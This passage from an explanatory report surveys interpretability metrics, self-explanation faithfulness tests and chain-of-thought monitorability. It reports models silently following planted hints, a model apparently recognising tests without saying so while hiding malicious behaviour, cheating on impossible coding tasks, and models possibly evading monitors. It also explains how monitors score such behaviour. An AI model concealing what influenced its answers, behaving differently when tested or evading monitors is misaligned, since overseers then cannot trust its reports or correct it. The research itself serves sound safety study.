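The faithfulness tests above mostly change a model's input and compare the outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out what the model's internal numbers represent and how the model combines them into an answer. They often report their progress as a fraction, such as "95% of the loss recovered". As with coverage, they use several different fractions, and the same method can score high on one and low on another.

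### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A layer has two main components. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) uses units called neurons to process the information at each token.

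Single neurons are hard to interpret because they usually respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern across many activations that corresponds to one concept, such as "Texas".

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few of them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard equations. If *x* is the list of activations, then

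*h* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

The autoencoder learns *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ in training, and ReLU turns negative values into 0. The list *h* gives the activity of each feature, and *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant *λ* times the total activity of the features, and it pushes the activity of most features to 0.

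A transcoder is closely related to a sparse autoencoder. It takes the same input as an MLP and reconstructs the MLP's output, so researchers can replace the MLP with it.

Explaining activations with either tool requires reconstructing them with the dictionary and then finding out what each feature means. Most explained fractions measure only one of these steps.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

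The simplest score for a reconstruction is

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

where *x̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model. One transcoder left 27.6% of the variance unexplained on average. But the unexplained share was under 4% in the last layer and over 40% in layers 15 to 19, so the average understates how much is unexplained in the middle of the model.

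Loss recovered measures whether the model still works with the reconstruction in place of its real activations. A language model's loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Then

loss recovered = (loss with the layer removed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer removed − normal loss)

Suppose that a model has a loss of 3.0, that setting one layer's activations to zero raises it to 11.0, and that the reconstruction gives 3.4. The loss recovered is

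(11.0 − 3.4) / (11.0 − 3.0) = 7.6 / 8.0 = 95%

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the ratio as the increase in loss with the reconstruction divided by the increase with zeros. That gives 0.4/8.0 = 5%, the share of the loss that the reconstruction fails to recover.

The missing 0.4 may be a much bigger problem than it seems when expressed as 5%, partly because the comparison is with a badly damaged model. A loss of 11.0 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 60,000, the same as guessing at random from a vocabulary of 60,000 tokens. A program that used only each token's overall frequency would do far better. If its loss were 7.0, it would "recover" half the loss without using the preceding text.

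The score also depends on what replaces the layer. If the researchers had used the layer's average activations instead of zeros, the loss might have risen only to 5.0, and the same reconstruction would have scored (5.0 − 3.4)/(5.0 − 3.0) = 80%.

The loss is also a logarithm, so an increase from 3.0 to 3.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by a third, from 5.0% to 3.3%. The damage may be concentrated in a few tokens. If the loss rises by 4 on one token in ten and is unchanged on the rest, the average rise is still 0.4. On the affected tokens, a probability of 50% would fall to less than 1%. If those tokens were the answers to arithmetic problems, the model would still write fluently but get the answers wrong.

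### A small part of the activations can matter most

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes experiments on Claude, the company's family of language models. The paper introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the model's activations that, on average over a thousand prompts, raises the model's score for saying that token now or later. Combinations of a few of these directions, typically 25 at most, make up what the paper calls the J-space.

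The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still produced fluent text but performed poorly on more complex reasoning.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

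The researchers scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them, so these percentages don't show how much effect each part has at its natural size. But when they also held the J-space fixed, the part outside it had no effect on the answer. A dictionary could therefore explain 90% of the variance and still miss what determines the model's reports about its own thoughts.

Conversely, a reconstruction can explain more variance without behaving more like the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a simple linear correction for the output. Their method left much more variance unexplained than a transcoder did, but it kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original ones. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture isn't relevant to the model's behaviour.

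### Scoring the descriptions

A dictionary may contain millions of features, far too many for people to describe, so researchers use a language model for this. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a typical procedure, applied to 100 randomly chosen neurons:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, reads the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and writes a description.
2. It then gets 20 new passages, of which 10 activate the neuron and 10 don't. Using only the description, it has to tell which are which.
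3. The score is the share it gets right, averaged over the neurons.

Random guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in ordinary networks scored between 0.57 and 0.67, and those in a network built to keep most of its neurons inactive scored 0.87.

The score depends on which passages are used, because a description may fit only those that activate a feature most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on randomly selected passages than on a mix that included the strongest activations, although the features still did better than the alternatives. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder over the full range.

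A feature's description can also be wrong and still score well. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, so telling them apart requires a sum like 37 + 58, which fits only the first. Ten passages of ordinary text that don't activate the feature are unlikely to include such a sum. The researchers found the mistake because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can test every relevant input for a feature that concerns, say, refusing harmful requests.

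### Similar scores for untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores can distinguish a trained language model from one that has learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers. Several kinds of saliency map failed this same check. They trained sparse autoencoders on both versions, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested the descriptions.

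For the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random code every time it occurred scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure. The trained and randomised versions often had similar reconstruction scores too. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower.

A random network can have features that are easy to describe because it still passes on information about its input. A feature that is active only on the word "Paris" can be described simply and accurately whether or not the network has learned anything about Paris. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as you would expect if they became more abstract, while in the randomised models features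 still responded to only one or a few tokens.

The descriptions of the random network's features may well be accurate, in which case the score correctly measures their accuracy. But because the score can be high for a network that has learned nothing, it isn't a valid measure of how much of a model's learned computation researchers have found. Heap and colleagues recommend always reporting the score for a randomised network as a baseline, along with a measure of how abstract the features are.

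They don't claim that the features of trained models are meaningless, and they mention a study of chess models in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Ordinary text may be a special case because many concepts have their own rare words, which a random network preserves. Loss recovered avoids this problem only because it isn't meaningful for a random network, whose loss is very high with or without the reconstruction.

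### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

A circuit is a set of a model's parts, such as features or neurons, and the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a particular task. In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* reviews the three criteria they proposed for a circuit.

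*M* is the model, *C* is the circuit, and *F* is a score on the task, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Researchers measure *F*(*C*) by disabling everything outside the circuit.

- The circuit is faithful if |*F*(*C*) − *F*(*M*)| is small, so that it does the task about as well as the whole model.
- It is complete if this difference stays small when you disable the same parts in both.
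- It is minimal if every part matters, at least once you have disabled some of the others.

Suppose that parts A and B can each find the right name without the other, and that part C only handles punctuation:

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no: without A, the circuit fails but the model still has B | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |
| A, B and C | yes | yes | no: C never matters |

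A developer who knew only that circuit A was faithful might disable A to stop the behaviour, and find that it continued.

Many methods for finding circuits miss such backups because they remove one part at a time, and removing A or B alone changes nothing. These methods do find combinations in which both parts are necessary, like short history and high utilisation in the credit model. The reverse test restores one part at a time to a disabled model, which reveals backups but misses necessary combinations. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two tests to find both.

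Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found the scores highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the method, and argues that the method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. For example, researchers could replace the activations outside the circuit with those from the same sentence with different names. The replacements would still carry the information that the sentence is about giving someone a drink, so the circuit would only have to supply the name. If researchers set those activations to zero instead, the circuit would also have to recognise the sentence, so a circuit that passed the first test could fail this one.

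*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the full model's most likely next tokens. A score based only on the top answer would therefore overstate how much of the model's computation such a circuit contains.

### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues looked for one circuit that performs a whole task. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, instead trace how a model arrives at its next token on a single prompt:

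1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. They put the transcoder in place of all the MLPs and leave attention as it was. The result is the replacement model.
3. For the prompt under study, they add an error term wherever the transcoder's reconstruction is off, and fix attention to what it was in the original model.
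4. They draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to the next.
5. They remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.

After step 2, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were harder than average because the researchers excluded those on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. After step 3, the outputs always match, but only because the error terms make up the difference.

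Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Texas was an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

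Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them as the website Neuronpedia computes them for features that a user has grouped. Applied to all the features in a graph, the definitions are roughly:

- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.
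- The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without starting at an error term.

Suppose a graph is a chain of three steps from a token to the output, and each node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error term. The completeness score is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, because errors contribute some of the influence at every step. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, the completeness score was 80% and the replacement score was 61%. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 78% and 37%.

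The cross-layer version probably does so much better on the replacement score partly because its chains are shorter. On another prompt, its average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the separate transcoders. But the original model may take those extra steps. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers in the separate transcoders' graph, but not in the cross-layer graph. If this also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is less accurate.

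Neither score measures whether anyone understands the features. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph made of all the model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because it needs no reconstruction and so has no error terms, but such a graph would be unreadable. Making a graph readable lowers its scores. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

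The scores also don't account for unexplained attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Attention selected that option, and the method doesn't explain attention. A graph can therefore omit the crucial step without containing more error terms.

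Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say this is difficult to quantify. They chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves. They also say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the share of the model's computation that they understood must be much smaller than a quarter.

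Other groups report higher scores for smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents open-source software for the method, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The completeness score does not mean that researchers understand 95% of GPT-2.

### Whether larger dictionaries would help

Researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of a model's computation that their dictionaries fail to reconstruct. It can include what a safety researcher wants to see. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask it for malicious software. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

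Ameisen and colleagues think dark matter, the part of the model's computation that their features don't capture, exists partly because their dictionaries are too small to include every concept the model represents. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Larger dictionaries reduced the error, so adding features should remove some of the remaining error.

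*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders will eventually explain all of a model's activations. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the autoencoders' error, which is the part of the activations they fail to reconstruct. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, and autoencoders trained on it did worse. Yet it contributed its proportional share of the increase in the model's loss when reconstructions replaced the original activations, so it isn't harmless noise.

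Larger transcoders may also learn more features that depend on the training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes more than once. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in another run, compared with only 22,000 in a transcoder with a million. Many of the matching features corresponded to single neurons. Features without a match may still be meaningful, since a model's computation could have several useful descriptions, but then the number of described features depends as much on the dictionary as on the model.

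Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful copy of the model either. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the replacement model used for the graphs and made the same changes in the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but they differed more with each further layer. The differences were also slightly greater for larger dictionaries, which reconstruct better.

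### Putting features to use

Some researchers test how useful the features are, since no fraction settles how much they understand. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 study in which Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The autoencoders did no better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs no dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared transcoders with ordinary neurons in eight models, and the neurons did at least as well in all of them.

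The exception was detecting specific two-word phrases. For 76% of 1,500 phrases, the selected transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while almost none of the neurons were. Dictionaries thus seem to separate very specific concepts that neurons mix together.

Classification may also be the wrong test. A simple classifier is hard to beat when someone already knows what to look for and can supply labelled examples, and classification requires both. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, which people value for what it lets them discover. On this view, features are most useful when nobody knows yet what the model is doing.

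Safety audits are the most important case of this kind. In tests of Claude's behaviour, the Jacobian lens sometimes showed words like "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised that it was being tested even though it didn't say so. Removing the representations of these words could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. An auditor who read only the model's answers might have concluded that it was safe. The lens also gave revealing results for two models deliberately trained to misbehave, showing "secretly" and "trick" for one that was disposed to write malicious code.

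These results make a better case for interpretability than any of the fractions, but the researchers already knew the models' faults. With a new model, an auditor who finds no suspicious words needs to know how often the lens misses a bad intention. It can miss some because it only detects concepts with single-token names. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would have to hide different faults in many models and count how often auditors find them without being told what they are.

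## Explanations that language models write about themselves

The simplest way to get an explanation for a language model's answer is to ask the model for one. This doesn't require training a dictionary of features, and the model will write a fluent reason for any answer within seconds. A company can therefore reach an explanation rate of 100% by adding one sentence to the model's instructions. Researchers have developed several ways to test whether the reasons are true.

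### Reasons written before and after the answer

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, through reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect this text to be informative: the training favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a good answer.

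Written reasoning can improve a model's answer without being a complete or accurate account of how the model reached it. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can influence the answer. But the model also computes a great deal in its activations, and training that rewards good answers doesn't require it to write that computation down. It could reach an answer early and then write an argument for it.

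A model writes a self-explanation after it has answered, by reading the question and its own answer and producing a text that fits both. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, call such explanations post hoc for this reason, even though the same model writes them. When a model answered a question wrongly, they had it explain the correct answer instead. That explanation may be sound, but it can't describe how the model reached its own answer, because the model had given a different one.

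Researchers can make part of the process faithful by construction. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. The program determines the answer, but how the model translates the question remains unexplained, as in the earlier word-problem system. The method works only for questions that a program can answer.

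### Mentioning a planted hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models prompts that nudged them towards a particular answer, for instance by attributing it to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the nudge. Later studies turned this into a standard test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
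3. If the model switches to D, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

The score is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers with an acknowledgement / all influenced answers

In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Young repeated the test with 12 models whose parameters are publicly available. He asked 498 questions and obtained 10,276 influenced answers, which he scored in two ways. One was to ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the rest to three other language models. The table shows some of the results:

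| Model | Chen and colleagues | Young, single judge | Young, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 75% or 95% in Young's, depending on the method used. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably explains part of the difference between the studies, and the model may have changed between them. Neither explains the gap between Young's own two figures, because both methods were applied to the same texts. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

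The methods differ most on the professor hint, where the keyword method found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases and the single judge in 53.9%. A model might write "the professor says D, but let me check" and then argue for D, which mentions the hint without acknowledging that it changed the answer.

Acknowledgement rates also vary with the kind of hint. According to the single judge, models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An average across kinds of hint therefore depends on which kinds the researchers included.

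The rate also leaves out how often hints work. Qwen3.5-27B switched to the hinted answer 44.6% of the time, and Seed-1.6-Flash did so 22.4% of the time. Multiplying each figure by the share of switches without an acknowledgement gives

Qwen3.5-27B: 44.6% × 31.7% ≈ 14%

Seed-1.6-Flash: 22.4% × 60.3% ≈ 14%

Both models silently followed the hint about equally often, although one has a much better faithfulness rate. (These figures are approximate, because the influence rates include a sixth kind of hint that the judge didn't assess.)

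Most users never read the chain of thought. In a rougher count based only on keywords, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A developer who can read the chain of thought would therefore get a very different impression of the model than a customer who sees only the final answer.

### Editing the reasoning

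Another way to test a chain of thought is to change it and see whether the answer changes. In the earlier word problem with three operations, the model writes that 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30 and half of 30 is 15. A researcher changes the first result from 36 to 46, deletes the later steps and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the text, it should answer (46 − 6) / 2 = 20. If it still answers 15, it may not have needed the written steps, or it may have corrected the mistake.

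In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting mistakes into it. The dependence varied substantially from task to task, so a result for arithmetic is weak evidence about, for example, legal questions.

This test can't detect a cause that the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model sees the professor's hint, writes a bad argument for D without mentioning the hint, and then answers D because of the argument. Changing the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the test, even though the model wouldn't have argued for D without the hint.

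### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores hints produces no cases to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test without this problem. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. It works as follows:

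1. A model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first patient and the first model's answer, and predicts its answer for the other patient.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
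5. The researchers ask the first model about the other patient and check both predictions.

The score, which they call normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is this 9.55-point improvement divided by the 27.5 points that were possible, or about 35%. A gain of 0 would mean that the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain would mean that they made the predictors less accurate.

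Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and averaged the results of five predictors. Every model had a positive gain, from 11% for the smallest model to 36.5%. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how models decide. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the predictors' remaining errors. For one model with a gain of 36%, a perfect predictor could have reached 78%.

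However, explanations written by other models provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so it doesn't come mainly from a model's special knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the average gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3 percentage points in the other families. Self-explanations had a small but consistent advantage, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons.

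Part of the benefit also comes from making predictors less likely to wrongly predict that the answer will change. When the answer stayed the same, they made this mistake in 17 to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12 to 20% with one. Stronger predictors made it less often and gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for weaker ones, so the score depends on which predictor is used.

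Mayne and colleagues classed between 5 and 15% of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. Some of these cases may just have been hard, since the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

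Such averages can hide failures on particular topics. The gain was 42.8% on the diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas like this one, and Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from Google, had a gain of −30.4% on those dilemmas. All seven tasks were yes-or-no questions that gave the model no obvious incentive to misreport its reasons, so the results may not hold for open-ended work.

More reasoning hardly increased the gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain was slightly higher at its highest reasoning effort than with no reasoning, and the differences between GPT-5.2's reasoning levels were within the margin of error. For the Qwen 3 models, short explanations written for the user also helped predictors more than the full chain of thought, which was over five times as long on average. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the explanations name the important features directly, while a predictor has to search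 for them in the chain of thought.

### Three different faults

An explanation can leave out a cause, state a false one, or give the reader nothing to work with. Suppose that a language model refuses a loan because the applicant's income is low and because a note in her file recommends refusal. Three possible explanations have different faults:

| Explanation | Fault | Mentions the note? | Helps predict other decisions? |
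|---|---|---|---|
| "Her income is too low." | leaves out a cause | no | yes, if the other files have no such note |
| "She changes jobs too often." (This had no effect.) | states a false cause | no | no, it misleads |
| "I considered the whole file, including her income and the note." | hardly informative | yes | hardly |

Only the third explanation would pass a hint test based on keywords, while the first would score highest on a prediction test. Editing the reasoning instead tests whether the model used the text to reach its answer, and any of the three explanations could pass or fail that test.

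Young found far more acknowledgements of hints in the chain of thought than in the final answer, whereas Mayne and colleagues found the explanations for users more informative. These findings appear to conflict, but both may hold because the two kinds of text contain different information. A short explanation can list the features that usually matter and omit an unusual influence on one answer. The chain of thought may include that influence among hundreds of words that don't help with the next case.

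Dhaini and colleagues found that two faithfulness measures could also disagree substantially in how they ranked the same self-explanations.

### A trustworthiness score for explanations

One of those two measures comes from Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, who combine plausibility and faithfulness into a Language Explanation Trustworthiness Score. If *P* is the plausibility score and *F* the faithfulness score, both between 0 and 1, then

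*T* = (*P* + *F*)/2 − (*P* − *F*)² / (2(*P* + *F*))

The first term is the average, and the second is a penalty for a gap between the two scores. The formula simplifies to

*T* = 2*PF* / (*P* + *F*)

which is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers. In one example, the model Gemma explained whether surgeons should transplant kidneys from elderly donors into young patients. It scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness, so *T* is 0.61, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67.

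An explanation with a plausibility of 0.47 and a faithfulness of 0.87 would also score 0.61, although the first explanation is much more likely to mislead a doctor. The penalty also lowers the score for any gap between plausibility and faithfulness, even when a faithful explanation looks implausible because the model is bad, as in the newsgroup example.

Both scores also have problems. Plausibility is the average of correctness, which is mainly similarity to an expert's explanation, and consistency, which is 1 minus the variance of that similarity over repeated or reworded questions. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so consistency can hardly fall below 0.75, and it was above 0.96 for all six models in the study. One of them, Meditron, scored only 0.33 for correctness on a set of questions about pain treatment, but consistency raised its plausibility to 0.66.

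Faithfulness has three parts:

- Another language model writes questions based on the explanation, and the original model judges whether the explanation answers them. This tests whether the text is coherent, which a made-up explanation can be.
- The other model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the original model gets credit for switching. A model that follows any argument put in front of it would do well, even if its first explanation had nothing to do with its first answer.
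- The original model names five important words in its input, and the researchers remove them. It gets credit for recognising that it no longer has enough information. This comes closest to testing what the answer depended on, but Meditron scored well on the pain questions because it tended to answer "Unknown" by default.

The combined LExT score mixes agreement with experts, steadiness, coherence, tendency to change an answer, and dependence on certain words. It doesn't measure the system's trustworthiness. On a set of biomedical research questions, Gemma had the highest LExT score, 0.69, and a published accuracy of 66%. MMed-Llama3 had the highest accuracy, 80%, but a LExT score of 0.52.

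### What a monitor can detect

A developer may only need to know whether a model did one particular thing, such as cheating on a task, rather than everything that led to its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, published by OpenAI in December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the chain of thought, the actions or both. The idea had gained attention earlier that year, when *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

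Monitorability doesn't require faithfulness. A chain of thought may give a poor account of how a model solved a problem and still reveal that it cheated. Conversely, Guan and colleagues point out that completely faithful reasoning in French would be unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French. A monitorability score therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, and a better monitor can raise it without any change in the model.

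Their score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor flags 90% of the runs in which a model cheated and clears 95% of the others, its score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores about 0.25.

To compute the score, researchers need to know what the model actually did. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test:

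- In intervention tests, they change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect its influence.
- In process tests, they choose problems with few possible solutions. One physics question has only three known routes to the answer, each using particular results from relativity. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should find one of them in its reasoning.
- In outcome-property tests, they can establish the behaviour from the result. If a coding task is impossible but the program passes its tests, the model must have cheated.

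Like intervention tests, the hint test can miss some of the influence it is meant to detect. Suppose a model would guess among four options without the hint, and so pick the hinted option 25% of the time. Given the hint, the model follows it in 80% of cases and guesses in the rest, so it picks the hinted option 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of the time. The hint was responsible for 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of these answers. But researchers see only the rise from 25% to 85%, so they can conclude only that the hint influenced at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of them.

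Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor the maximum sensitivity score if it flags 71%. In this example, it could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get that score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) likewise warns that a model might have given the hinted answer even without the hint. This problem does not arise if the model never gives that answer without the hint.

Guan and colleagues found that most of the reasoning models they tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a developer could make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this takes more computing and slightly reduces ability. Mayne and colleagues found that extra reasoning hardly helps predictors, which is consistent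 with this result because a monitor looks for evidence of one known behaviour.

Here too, results can be good overall but poor on a particular task. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on a task that tests whether models flatter users when judging the users' personal conflicts. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, improved results, but more because of the reasoning it wrote before replying than because of the reply itself.

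Some of these tests also require the model to misbehave. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied OpenAI's tests to DiffusionGemma and found it about as monitorable as Gemma, a more conventional model. But DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one outcome-property dataset that OpenAI had released, so the researchers couldn't score that category. Models may also evade monitoring once deployed, so a good test score doesn't guarantee that monitoring will detect misbehavior.

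OpenAI has since released much of its test material and added results for older models to its published reports, which makes changes over time easier to see. In September 2026, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying model card, which describes "a substantial decrease". Astra scored significantly lower at most output lengths, so shorter outputs can't fully explain the decrease.

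OpenAI regards alignment (training the model to behave as intended) as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, but it still monitors all external uses in which Astra can operate tools. The lower score makes a clean report from the monitor less reassuring. If 10 of 1,000 runs involve misbehaviour, a monitor that catches 90% of it misses one run, and one that catches 60% misses four. The lower score doesn't show that Astra misbehaves more often or that its reasoning is less faithful.

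## What different audiences need from an explanation

A metric is only informative for people whose question it helps answer. The monitors in the previous section help developers catch a particular kind of misbehaviour, but they are no use to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do about it.

### Four audiences and their questions

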